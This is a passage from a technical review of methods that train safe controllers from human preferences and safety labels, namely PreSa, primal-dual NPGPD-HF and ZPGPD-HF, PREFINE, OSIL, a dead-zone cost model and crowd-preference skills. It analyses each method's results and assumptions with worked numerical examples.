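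On four BulletGym tasks, removing the class weights raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72 and lowered the reward from 0.28 to 0.02. Gong and colleagues attribute this to unequal numbers of safe and unsafe segments, but that imbalance can't fully explain it. Without weights, $\eta$ is the ratio of safe to unsafe segments, which for BallCircle is between 0.2 and 0.66. BallCircle's cost was 5.49 without weights but 0.14 with weights and $\eta = 0.5$, which is within that range. The overall size of the weights, which the formula for $\eta$ does not fix, probably matters as well.

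The reference point also contributes to safety. Without it, a segment's score is compared with zero instead of the dataset average. Removing it raised the average BulletGym cost from 0.81 to 1.93 and the reward from 0.41 to 0.53, and only three of the eight tasks stayed within the cost limit.

### Wrong answers and fewer answers

To simulate labeling mistakes, Gong and colleagues randomly flipped some of the safety labels on four BulletGym tasks. PreSa's average cost over the four tasks rose from 0.29 with clean labels to 0.43 with 10% flipped, 0.71 with 20% and 0.91 with 30%. PreSa stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks at 10% and on two at 30%. In practice, the damage at these error rates was moderate, although random errors can in theory make the target for $\delta$ unattainable.

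Flipping 30% of the preferences, by contrast, left the average cost on the same tasks low, at about 0.26, but reduced the average reward from 0.28 to 0.16. Wrong labels thus mainly reduced safety and wrong preferences mainly reduced reward, as one would hope from a method that keeps the two judgements separate.

With 30% of labels flipped, Binary Alignment had a cost of 0.13 on BallRun, compared with 1.49 for PreSa, which contradicts Gong and colleagues' claim that PreSa consistently outperforms the baselines under noise. Oddly, Binary Alignment was far less safe when the labels were correct, with a cost of 4.79. Because random errors improved its result so much, the poor result with correct labels probably reflects unstable training or badly chosen settings, so Binary Alignment may be capable of better results than the table shows.

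PreSa needs fewer comparisons than the main experiments used. Its average cost in BulletGym was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000, close to the 0.81 with 10,000. The average reward hardly changed. Two thousand pairs still require 6,000 answers, one preference and two safety labels per pair, but a small team could provide them.

Longer segments would reduce the labelling work per step. On the seven BulletGym tasks with long enough runs, the average cost was 1.05 with 32-step segments, 0.91 with 64 and 0.90 with 128. PreSa therefore works with labels that cover more steps, although on DroneRun the 128-step version incurred no cost but also earned no reward.

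### Dropping pairs with an unsafe winner

Leaving out every pair in which the preferred segment is unsafe could in principle remove about half of the conflict between the two signals before training. It also removes every pair of two unsafe segments. When Gong and colleagues tried this in BulletGym, average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 and average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05.

They conclude that even preferences about unsafe behaviour carry useful information about reward. The policies failed in two ways that the averages don't show. On three tasks they became very unsafe, with costs between 3.2 and 5.5. On the other five they stayed within the limit, but on three of those they earned almost no reward or none at all.

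The filter removes a lot of data. In BallRun at the tightest budget, 80% of segments are unsafe, so the filter keeps between 4% and 36% of the pairs if they are random. But PreSa earned an average reward of 0.42 with only 100 pairs, so a shortage of data can't explain the collapse. It seems more likely that the remaining pairs are misleading. The safe segment wins every remaining comparison with an unsafe one, so the preferences push the policy in the same direction as the labels. In the full dataset, fast but unsafe segments win many comparisons, which counteracts this push. Without those wins, the policy may move past the safe behaviour in the data and into actions the data doesn't contain. The results on BallRun, CarCircle and DroneCircle fit this explanation, since the reward there fell below that of the worst recorded trajectory.

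SafeDPO instead keeps the pairs in which an unsafe response is preferred to a safe one and swaps the two, which worked well for chatbots. Gong and colleagues' test therefore doesn't directly measure the effect of swapping. But if the explanation above is right, swapping could worsen the results for a controller, because it adds more pairs that push away from the unsafe data.

### People judging simulated driving

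The last experiment used human feedback on two tasks in a simple highway simulator, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. In both, the car should reach its destination quickly without a collision. Gong and colleagues trained driving policies with different cost functions, saved versions of them at various stages, and sampled pairs of segments from their driving. People then judged which segment did the task better, whether each segment was safe, and which was better overall. They made each of the three judgments in a separate session, with the segments in a new random order, so that one answer would influence the others less.

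PreSa and adapted Safe RLHF learned from the separate judgements. Contrastive preference learning, the third method, learned only from the overall preferences. It used the same kind of preference loss as PreSa but had no constraint. Human evaluators then watched runs of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy.

| Method | Safe, intersection | Safe, U-turn | Safe, average | Task completion relative to PreSa |
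| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% | 1.00 |
| One overall preference | 80% | 73% | 77% | 0.91 |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% | 63% | 0.87 |

PreSa did best on both counts, but the study is small. The evaluation used ten runs per method across three training seeds, which seems to mean 30 runs per task. On that reading, PreSa drove safely in 51 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the policy trained on overall preferences. That difference could easily be chance. The gap between PreSa and adapted Safe RLHF is too large to be chance, unless results vary a lot between seeds. Gong and colleagues don't report how many people gave the feedback or how many pairs they judged, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on particular evaluators.

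The comparison also bears on whether to ask two questions instead of one, and the theoretical case for two is good. Suppose an evaluator compares the driver's behaviours A, B and C overall, scoring each by its reward minus some multiple of its cost. If she subtracts the cost once, the scores are 6, 5 and 1. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 2$, the best policy then plays A 59% of the time and has an expected cost of 2.7, over the budget of 2. If she subtracts it twice, the scores are 2, 4 and 1, A's share falls to 23% and the expected cost is 1.6. Whether the policy is safe therefore depends on how heavily she privately weighs the cost, and the limit can't be recovered from overall preferences. Separate answers make the limit explicit, and if it changes, people have to redo only the safety labels.

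The driving study's results are consistent with Dai and colleagues' finding that annotators agree more when asked separate questions, but they don't isolate the effect of splitting the question. PreSa had three answers for each pair, compared with one for the overall-preference method, and it also had a safety constraint. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of answers, for instance by collecting three times as many overall comparisons.

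## A primal-dual method that learns from feedback without a reward model

PreSa's constraint measures how well a policy's scores sort recorded segments into safe and unsafe ones, which poorly predicts how the policy itself will drive. Qiang Liu, Adrienne Kline and Ermin Wei also do without reward and cost models, but their evaluators judge what the current policy does. They keep the constrained Markov decision process and its multiplier, but replace the rewards and costs in the usual algorithm with estimates from people's votes.

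Their two algorithms, NPGPD-HF and ZPGPD-HF, need the same three kinds of judgement as Safe RLHF: which behaviour is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single behaviour is harmless at all. Safe RLHF fits one cost model to the last two, while Liu and colleagues use them separately. They use the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to estimate how a change in the policy would affect each, which gives the direction of the policy update. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, so they use the yes-or-no judgements to estimate the policy's distance from the limit, and use that distance to update the multiplier.

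Each step receives a reward and a harmlessness score, both between 0 and 1. The constraint requires the expected discounted sum of harmlessness scores, $V_g$, to be at least $b$. If cost is defined as 1 minus harmlessness, this is equivalent to the usual upper limit on expected discounted cost, here $1/(1-\gamma) - b$.

### One update of NPGPD-HF

The policy is a table with one adjustable number $\theta_{s,a}$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. To decide whether to raise an action's probability, the algorithm runs the current policy twice from the same state. One run starts with that action, and the other starts with one chosen by the policy. The average difference between the two runs' totals is the action's advantage.

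Nobody observes the totals, so $M$ evaluators watch both runs and vote on which was more helpful and which more harmless. If a fraction $p$ of them favour the run that starts with the action, the estimated difference is

$$\sigma^{-1}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function again. This inverts the Bradley–Terry model. With $N$ pairs of runs, the algorithm averages the $N$ estimates.

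Suppose the action is an overtake and there are 64 evaluators. If 40 of them find the run with the overtake more helpful, its estimated reward advantage is $\ln(40/24) = 0.51$. If 20 find it more harmless, its harmlessness advantage is $\ln(20/44) = -0.79$. With a multiplier of 1 on the harmlessness advantage, the sum is $-0.28$ and the overtake becomes less likely. With a multiplier of 0.5, the sum is $+0.12$ and it becomes more likely.

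For the multiplier, the algorithm draws a starting state, runs the policy once more and asks the evaluators whether that run was harmless. If 45 of 64 say yes, the estimated margin above the limit is $\hat h = \ln(45/19) \approx 0.86$. The two updates are then

$$\theta_{s,a} \leftarrow \theta_{s,a} + \frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\big( \hat A_r + \lambda \hat A_g \big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta_2\, \hat h,$$

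where $\hat A_r$ and $\hat A_g$ are the two estimated advantages, and the algorithm keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a fixed cap. A positive margin therefore lowers the multiplier. In a run of 400 updates with $\gamma = 0.9$, the step size that Liu and colleagues prescribe is 0.005, so $\lambda$ would fall from 1 to about 0.996. If only 19 evaluators had said yes, it would have risen by the same amount.

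The policy update is the closed form behind DPO, with the current policy in place of the reference policy and the estimated advantage in place of the reward. The prescribed step is large. With four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, an advantage of $-0.28$ divides the overtake's weight by about 2,200. The voting noise in that estimate has a standard error of 0.37, so another panel could easily have produced a positive estimate, which would have raised the weight. Because $\theta$ sums the updates, random errors tend to cancel over many of them, but systematic errors don't, which is why the size of the panel matters so much.

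### Reading a distance from disagreement

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024), which introduced the inversion step for problems without a constraint, models each person's opinion of a behaviour as a value that everyone shares plus private noise. The larger the difference in shared value, the less often noise overturns it and the more lopsided the vote, so yes-or-no answers can reveal the size of the difference. The distribution of the noise determines the *link function*, the curve from differences to vote shares. Gumbel noise gives the logistic curve, and normally distributed noise gives a slightly different one.

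A panel can thus recover some of the information about severity that a single label leaves out. In the driving example, A is 2 units over the limit and B is 1 unit under it, so about 12% of evaluators would call A safe and 73% would call B safe. With 64 evaluators, the estimate of 0.86 has a standard error of 0.27, so the run was probably within the limit.

Each run needs its own panel, because pooling votes across runs gives the wrong average margin. If one run is 3 units above the limit and another is 1 unit below, the average margin is 1. Their expected shares of "harmless" votes are 95% and 27%, which average 61%, but converting 61% back to a margin gives only 0.45.

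A learned model needs fewer answers because it combines answers about different runs. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, show that an agent can learn from a single good-or-bad label per run if the labels follow a parametric model with unknown parameters. Liu and colleagues cite this work to justify their safety question. Their own algorithms do not fit such a model and use each panel's votes for only one update, but they avoid a learned model's errors, including those that appear when the policy moves away from the data used to train the model.

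The safety question is also hard to answer, because evaluators have to judge whether the discounted total of harmlessness exceeds $b$. People would more naturally judge whether anything bad happened. A run can also fail just because it is short. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 8$, a perfectly harmless run of 15 steps totals only 7.9.

### What happens when everyone agrees

If all 64 evaluators call a run harmless, $p$ is 1 and the inverse is infinite, so the algorithm clips $p$ to keep the estimate from exceeding the largest possible total, which is about 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. If 63 do, the estimate is 4.1. A run that is really 5 units above the limit gets a unanimous vote 65% of the time, so its estimate averages 7.9.

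More careful and consistent evaluators would make the constraint even less accurate. If they had no private noise at all, a run even slightly above the limit would get an estimate of $+10$ and a run even slightly below it would get $-10$, so only the shares of safe and unsafe runs would matter. The multiplier would stop moving, on average, when half the runs were safe. In the driving example, a policy that plays A half the time and B half the time would hold the multiplier steady, although its expected cost is 2.5 and the budget is 2.

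Real annotators disagree on BeaverTails safety labels as often as we would expect if every answer were about 2.2 units from the limit. At that distance, a panel of 64 would be unanimous in about one vote in a thousand. But the dataset presumably mixes obvious cases, on which everyone agrees, with borderline ones.

The disagreement also has to be random. Suppose 70% of evaluators accept any overtake that ends without a collision and 30% accept none. A wide, slow overtake and a reckless one that avoids a collision would then get the same share of votes and the same estimated margin, 0.85. Adding evaluators would only make the estimate of that 70/30 split more precise.

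A mistake about the overall amount of noise matters less. If people are twice as consistent as the algorithm assumes, all the estimates double, but the zero point does not move and the multiplier can adjust to the new scale. An error in the shape of the curve matters more. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) trained simulated robots without a constraint and generated preferences from a linear curve while the inversion method assumed a logistic one. The inversion method's return was 22% lower on one robot and 8% lower on another than when the assumption was correct. The paper's new method, which uses only the direction of the majority vote, lost 3% and 2%.

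That remedy is hard to apply to the multiplier, because using only the majority verdict on each run brings back the limit at half the runs. In the theory for Sign-SZPO, evaluators can judge a batch of runs by its average, which would fix this in principle. But according to the paper, people may not be able to average over a large batch.

### Comparing a policy with a perturbed copy

NPGPD-HF needs comparisons for every action in every state. ZPGPD-HF compares whole policies instead, an idea that also comes from Zhang and Ying. It picks a random direction $v$ in the space of all $d$ parameters, moves the policy a distance $\mu$ in that direction, and runs the original and the perturbed policy from the same starting state. Evaluators compare the two runs for helpfulness and for harmlessness. If a fraction $p$ favour the perturbed policy's run, the estimated gradient is

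$$\frac{d}{\mu}\,\sigma^{-1}(p)\,v.$$

The policy moves along $v$ if the perturbation helped and the opposite way if it hurt. A single comparison tests only one direction out of $d$, but the average over many random directions points approximately along the true gradient. The multiplier update works as before, using yes-or-no judgements of the original policy's run.

The perturbation can't be very small, because the gradient estimate multiplies any error in the estimated difference by $d/\mu$. With 40 parameters and $\mu = 0.1$, an error of 0.25, which is typical for a close vote among 64 people, becomes an error of 100 in the gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore choose $\mu$ according to the size of the voting error. For 64 evaluators and a logistic link, their formula gives a $\mu$ of at least 1.2, which changes each parameter by about 0.19.

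In the version they analyse, those parameters are the action probabilities. Randomly perturbing them by that amount generally gives numbers that don't add up to one, and some may be negative. The algorithm as written corrects this after each update but not for the perturbed copy, so an implementation needs an added rule for turning the perturbed numbers back into a policy.

### The convergence bound

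For NPGPD-HF, Liu and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in reward over $T$ updates satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[ V_r^* - V_r^{(t)} \big] \;\le\; C\,\Big( T^{-1/2} + L\,(M^{-1}\log M)^{1/2} + \gamma^H/(1-\gamma) \Big),$$

where $V_r^*$ is the expected total reward of the best safe policy, $V_r^{(t)}$ that of the policy at update $t$, and $C$ a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The same bound holds for the amount by which average harmlessness falls short of $b$.

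The first term is the optimisation error, which shrinks with more updates. The second is the error from estimating vote shares with only $M$ evaluators, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the inverse link function. The third arises because evaluators watch runs of length $H$, although the task has no fixed end. This term is 0.002 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 80$. The number of runs $N$ doesn't appear, so the theorem holds with one pair per state and action.

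The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the link functions and that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack. The size of the slack also sets the cap on the multiplier. The states and actions must be finite, and the algorithm must be able to start a run from any state with any action, which for a car requires a simulator.

In exchange, the guarantee is global, which means it bounds the distance to the best safe policy. Zhang and Ying's earlier result shows only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, 2022) had already proved global convergence for the underlying method with numerical feedback. The new result shows that votes can replace the numbers, though this introduces the second term.

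The second term can be very large. For a logistic link and totals up to 10, $L$ is about 22,000. With 64 evaluators, the term is then about 5,600, ignoring the constant $C$, although no policy can fall short by more than 10. Getting it below 1 would take about 11 billion evaluators for each run. $L$ grows exponentially with the totals, and in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the error from yes-or-no feedback likewise grows exponentially with the length of the labelled segment. But the bound covers the worst case, and when the runs differ little, the votes are close and the slope is about 4, so the method can work far better than the bound suggests.

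The guarantee also covers only the average over all updates, so even the endless cycle between A and B in the toy case would satisfy it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard methods of this type may be unstable in their last iterations.

The bound for ZPGPD-HF is weaker. Its first term is $d/T^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates, and the other two terms carry a factor of $d^{3/2}$, which is about 253 for 40 parameters. The theorem gives the voting error as $\sqrt{\log M/M}$ for reward and $(\log M/M)^{1/4}$ for the constraint, but the proof seems to support only the slower fourth-root rate for both.

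### A test with simulated evaluators

Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms on one randomly generated problem with 10 states and 4 actions. They set $\gamma = 0.9$, $H = 80$ and $b = 0.55$, and simulated 16, 64 or 256 evaluators per question.

With NPGPD-HF, the reward gap fell quickly and then levelled off. Most of the improvement from adding evaluators came between 16 and 64, and 256 did hardly better than 64. The constraint violation fell at about the same rate for all three panel sizes. ZPGPD-HF was much slower and depended more on the number of evaluators. Its reward gap stayed markedly larger with 16 evaluators than with 64 or 256.

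The results show that the algorithms can work when their assumptions hold, but the test is easy. The simulated evaluators follow exactly the logistic curve that the algorithms invert, and they probably also disagree often. Unscaled totals would average about 5, so a threshold of 0.55 makes sense only if the researchers scaled the totals to roughly between 0 and 1. On that scale, even the largest possible difference splits the vote only 73% to 27%, so panels are hardly ever unanimous.

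The levelling-off is also hard to interpret. The paper computes the optimal reward by value iteration, which normally finds the best policy without any constraint. If the plotted gap is measured from that policy, part of it is reward lost to the safety constraint and would remain even with perfect feedback. The paper also doesn't compare its method with one that fits reward and cost models, so the test can't show whether avoiding those models helps.

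### How many answers it takes

This small problem has 40 combinations of state and action. With one pair of runs for each combination, two comparison questions per pair and 64 evaluators, a single update of NPGPD-HF takes $40 \times 2 \times 64 = 5{,}120$ comparison answers, plus 64 safety judgements. At ten seconds an answer, that is over 14 hours of work. BeaverTails contains about 1.06 million judgements, enough for 204 such updates.

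ZPGPD-HF takes 128 comparisons and 64 safety judgements per update, 27 times fewer than NPGPD-HF, but it needs many more updates. Both algorithms need many more answers to become more accurate. Halving the error bound of NPGPD-HF takes four times as many updates and somewhat more than four times as many evaluators, so over 16 times as many answers. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with short runs and few evaluators and increasing both later, which would save some answers early on.

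The method could also work without the harmlessness comparisons. A panel's safety judgements give a margin for a single run, so the difference between two runs' margins estimates how much they differ in harm. The method would then need only the pairwise preferences and binary safety labels that PreSa uses. In the test problem, each update would use 3,200 labels instead of 2,560 comparisons, and the estimates would be about 40% noisier when votes are close.

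For a language model, each distinct conversation history is a separate state, so NPGPD-HF can't run in its present form. Liu and colleagues leave neural-network policies and realistic language tasks to future work. Zhang and Ying concede that the number of human queries may limit the practicality of their own method. In a grid world with 25 squares, it did almost as well with 100 simulated evaluators as with 1,000, but the smaller panel still gave 100,000 answers per update. They suggest using AI feedback instead, which would cost less. However, an AI judge that gives the same verdict every time is equivalent to a unanimous panel. If its answers are sampled, their randomness may not follow the assumed link function.

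## Methods that drop one of the two signals

Each update of NPGPD-HF requires thousands of answers from people, and even PreSa needs a preference and two safety labels for every pair of segments. People have less to do if either the preferences or the safety labels are replaced by another source. RLSF already takes the reward as given and learns costs from labels on whole trajectories. Four methods from 2026 use other substitutes: a controller that already does its task, a set of unlabelled recordings, a written reward, and the disagreement among people with different goals.

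### Making a capable controller safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a controller that does its task well but not safely. It fine-tunes the controller on 100 recorded trajectories with low cost and high reward and 20 with high cost, so that the controller acts like the safe ones and unlike the unsafe ones. Sorting trajectories into these two sets amounts to giving each a safety label, so the method uses no task preferences.

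DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so using it to train a controller requires two actions from the same state. Recorded runs almost never pass through exactly the same state, so PREFINE samples a second action from the current policy at each recorded state. It treats the recorded action as the winner if the trajectory is safe and the sampled action as the winner if it is unsafe. Verma and colleagues call the sampled actions a counterfactual trajectory, but these actions are never run in a simulator, and the states are still the recorded ones.

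Write $\Delta$ for the winner's log-probability ratio minus the loser's. The loss at a state from an unsafe trajectory is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and at a state from a safe one it is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a^+|s),$$

where $a^+$ is the recorded action. The $\lambda$ term is plain imitation of the safe runs, and it preserves the reward. Without it, the cost fell further but the return dropped sharply within the first 10,000 steps. As with SafeDPO, a loss that depends only on a gap between two actions can make both of them less likely.

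The imitation term also dominates early training. At the start, the trained policy equals the reference policy and every $\Delta$ is zero. The sampled actions then have no average effect, because raising or lowering the probability of a policy's own random choices with equal weight cancels out. The policy is left to imitate the safe runs with weight $\lambda + \beta/2$ and avoid the unsafe runs with weight $\beta/2$. The ratio of these weights is 65 to 1 with the SafetyGym settings ($\lambda = 1.6$, $\beta = 0.05$) and 11 to 1 with the BulletGym settings ($\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$).

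The loss treats a sampled action as worse than a safe recorded one and better than an unsafe one. Verma and colleagues checked this against the true costs. On HalfCheetah, a running task, they found mismatches in 70% of comparisons early on and 62% later. On Walker2d, the share fell from 54% to 38%. They treat a mismatch as a false comparison, but they define it as a pair with different safety labels, which a useful pair should have. On either reading, at least 30% of the pairs lack the contrast that the loss depends on.

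PREFINE was tested on 12 DSRL tasks, and the table gives averages over all 12, with costs normalised by the budget. SafeDICE is an earlier method that estimates which states and actions a safe policy would visit and imitates them.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting controller | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Imitation of the safe runs | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| Preference learning without the imitation term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
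| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

The abstract reports that violations fall by over 60% while the original reward behaviour is maintained, but the paper doesn't show how that figure was calculated. In the per-task results, the cost falls by between 73% and 99.7% from the starting controller, so the abstract if anything understates the safety improvement. However, the reward is not fully maintained, since the average falls by a quarter. It stays at 0.93 on Ant but drops from 0.95 to 0.41 on BallRun.

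PREFINE's large lead over imitation of the same safe runs is surprising, given how heavily its loss weights imitation. Part of the lead may come from starting with a capable controller. The paper doesn't report fine-tuning that controller on the safe runs alone, so it is unclear how much the 20 unsafe trajectories contribute.

PREFINE needs only 120 sorted trajectories, compared with the 20,000 labels and 10,000 preferences that PreSa used on each task. But the researchers picked those 120 using the true rewards and costs of the whole dataset. Someone without those rewards and costs would have to watch many trajectories to find 100 that were both safe and successful.

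### Inferring danger from a few bad examples

The only labelled data in *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) is a small set of "non-preferred" trajectories, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. The method also uses a large set of unlabelled trajectories, which should do the task well but can be anything from careful to reckless.

A cost model gives each state and action a number between 0 and 1. It learns from a Bradley–Terry loss that treats every non-preferred trajectory as more costly than every unlabelled one. Some of these comparisons are false, because some unlabelled runs are just as dangerous. Burnwal and colleagues found that this did no harm in their experiments, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose 30% of the unlabelled runs are reckless in exactly the same way as the non-preferred ones, and let $g$ be the gap in total cost between a reckless run and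 a careful one. The average loss is then

$$-0.7 \log\sigma(g) - 0.3 \log\sigma(0).$$

The false comparisons contribute only the constant term, so training still widens the gap. But they cause problems if the two sets differ in a way unrelated to safety. For example, if all the non-preferred recordings came from night-time driving, the model could lower its loss by treating darkness as dangerous.

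A second loss trains the model to form similar internal representations of steps from the same short stretch of a run, so that it tends to give neighbouring steps similar costs. Removing this loss made the final policies less safe. Stretches of a few steps worked better than stretches of 30 on the one task where the researchers varied the length.

The reward is unknown too. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward falls short of the recorded drivers' by at most a multiple of the square root of the largest KL divergence between them in any state. A policy that imitates the recordings closely everywhere therefore keeps most of their reward. In practice they use the average divergence instead of the largest, which the proof doesn't cover but which reduces to ordinary imitation. The policy minimises

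$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a|s)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0, \pi(s_0))\big],$$

where $Q_c$ is the learned estimate of the total cost to come.

OSIL addresses a problem with a cost budget, but the budget doesn't appear in this loss. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones. If the estimate is 1 unit higher, $\alpha$ is 2.7 times its base value, and if it is 1 unit lower, $\alpha$ is 0.37 times that value. Only differences between costs matter, so the costs don't need a zero point. However, OSIL then makes a policy safer than the recordings without targeting any particular cost limit.

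On six DSRL tasks, OSIL came close to the safety of the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) trained on true rewards and costs. On most of them, SafeDICE was about as unsafe as imitating all the unlabelled trajectories. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to SafeDICE's assumption that each unlabelled trajectory is either low-cost or high-cost. On a navigation task, OSIL still outperformed the other imitation methods with only 5 non-preferred trajectories, although it did worse than with 50.

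The paper's main result is that OSIL outperforms the best baseline by nearly 2.8 times. This figure probably uses the paper's cost scale, where zero is CDT's cost and one is the maximum. If so, the ratio depends on how safe CDT was and doesn't mean that OSIL had 2.8 times fewer violations.

### Comparisons of harm and the size of a violation

Li and colleagues take the reward as given, as RLSF does, and drop the task preferences. They learn the cost from harm comparisons and safety labels, and the labels set the cost's zero point, as in Safe RLHF.

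A cost model with a correct zero point can still misjudge whether a policy meets a limit on average cost. Suppose the limit is 20, nine runs in ten cost 10, and the tenth costs 150 because one collision led to several more. The average is 24, which is over the limit. A cost model that scores the good runs −1 and the bad one +5 ranks and classifies every run correctly, but its average score is −0.4, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Li and colleagues argue that this happens often, because violations tend to trigger further violations while the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce roughly symmetric scores.

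Their remedy is a *dead zone* of width $\delta$ above the limit. For an unsafe trajectory with predicted cost $\hat C$, they replace the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$ with

$$-\log\sigma(\hat C - \delta).$$

Like SafeDPO's margin, $\delta$ keeps pushing a run's score after the model has classified the run correctly. It also moves the boundary. Based on the labels alone, a run that splits the evaluators evenly gets a score of $\delta/2$ instead of zero, so it counts as over the limit. The dead zone might therefore help by making the constraint stricter. To test a simpler way of making it stricter, Li and colleagues gave the standard model lower limits on one navigation task, Goal. The true cost fell, but the balance between reward and safety was worse than with the dead zone.

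The dead zone provably gives every unsafe run a higher score throughout training. This makes the upper tail of the costs heavier, but not necessarily correct. Even error-free answers from evaluators show only the order of the runs and which side of the limit each is on. The answers would be the same if the bad run had a cost of 50 instead of 150, but the average cost would then be 14 and the policy would be within the limit.

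The right $\delta$ thus depends on the size of violations, which the feedback doesn't contain. On the two tasks used to compare values of $\delta$, 1 worked best, 0.1 helped little and 2 made the policy too cautious, but this comparison required the true costs. During policy training, an automatic rule adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share, which doesn't reveal the size of violations either.

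Policies trained with the dead zone stayed within the limit on all six robot tasks, while those trained with the standard cost model exceeded it on five. The dead-zone policies' returns ranged from 67% to almost 100% of what PPO-Lagrangian achieved with true costs. Each method had 20,000 simulated queries, and Li and colleagues used 18,000 of theirs before policy training began. When they left out the remaining 2,000, the cost on Goal rose from 18.5 to 22.7, over the limit of 20, and another navigation task also went slightly over. The evaluator therefore still has to be available while the policy trains, though for far fewer queries.

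### Overall preferences from people with different goals

Dropping the separate safety judgements is harder. An overall preference combines task performance and safety in one judgement, and in PreSa's small driving study, the policy trained on such preferences drove safely somewhat less often than PreSa did. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) use the preferences of many people who want different things but agree on what is dangerous.

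They write each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of $-K$ for every unsafe step. If no personal reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size and a trajectory has $L$ steps, then

$$K > 2 L\, r_{\max}$$

guarantees that everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. Even the most attractive unsafe run can't make up for a single penalty. One reward model fitted to everybody's answers then also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, given unlimited data.

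The condition can require a large $K$. In one of Lin and Brown's test environments, where a ball has to roll at a given speed between two walls, the personal reward is at most 1 per step and segments last 64 steps, so $K$ would have to exceed 128. They used 10 because larger penalties made it hard for their simulated agents to explore. Their method still worked there, since the condition covers the worst case.

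The pooled reward model also learns people's goals. It ranks trajectories by how often each would be preferred to a random alternative, so a person who supplies most of the answers can largely determine the order of the safe trajectories. Adding this model to the reward for a new task would bias the policy towards that person's goal.

Lin and Brown learn what people want from comparisons, without extracting safety as a separate quantity. They group the comparisons into sets of 16 from the same person, and a network summarises each set as a few numbers that represent what that person wants. A policy takes these numbers as input and learns to act as such a person would like. Each setting of the numbers is a *skill*. For a new task with a known reward, a second policy chooses a skill at every step but can't choose actions directly, so it avoids unsafe actions if every skill does.

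In the environment with walls, some simulated users want a speed of 0 and others a speed of 5, but all want the ball to stay between the walls. The new tasks have target speeds between 0 and 5. The table gives averages over six environments, scaled so that a reward of 1 matches CDT with true costs and a cost of 1 matches a policy trained only on the task reward.

| Method | Preferences used | Reward | Cost |
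| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | none | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned reward | about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus learned reward | overall | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, two versions | overall | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

Adding a learned reward works well when the preferences concern only safety, but clearly worse when they mix safety with personal goals. Skill methods recover about half of that loss and are less affected by unbalanced data. When one simulated user supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, the average reward over ten relative weights fell from 1.07 to 0.93 with an added learned reward, but by at most 0.02 with the skill methods.

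Lin and Brown also tested their method on a toy language task, in which it chose between two replies about pets, some containing abusive text. It never chose a harmful reply and earned a reward of 0.75. Half of the test pairs contain a harmful reply. If harmful text is equally likely in either reply, the task rewards the harmful one in half of those pairs, so 0.75 is the most any harmless policy can earn.

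Safety information can be lost in several ways. Randomly flipping preferences raised the cost while hardly changing the reward. Using fewer comparisons per person also made the policies less safe. With few comparisons, the training data may contain only a choice between two unsafe runs, from which the network may learn that the person wants the less unsafe one. In the main experiments, every simulated user judged the same pairs. When each judged different pairs, as real people probably would, the average cost of one version rose from 0.02 to 0.10.

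Budgets also raise problems in principle. Lin and Brown describe a two-step task with a budget of 1, where one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and another incurs a cost of 1 at the second. Each skill stays within budget on its own, but starting with the first and switching to the second incurs a cost of 2. Keeping the same skill for longer reduces this risk but makes the policy less flexible. And if people tolerate different amounts of harm, the only limit they all agree on is the most permissive one.

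The method also can't distinguish safety from other things people agree on. If everyone liked driving close to the car in front, the skills would include it. All the preferences in these experiments came from formulas with a shared safety penalty, so it is still unknown whether real people's answers have this structure.

### What takes the place of the missing judgements

| Method | Judgements it does without | What it has to assume instead |
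| --- | --- | --- |
| PREFINE | task preferences | The starting controller and the safe runs already do the task well |
| OSIL | task preferences, and labels on most runs | The unlabelled runs do the task well and are safer on average than the bad examples |
| Constraint inference with a dead zone | task preferences | The given reward is right, and $\delta$ suits the size of the violations |
| Skills from crowd preferences | safety labels | People share one strict idea of danger, and their goals are varied enough to cover the new task, whose reward is known |

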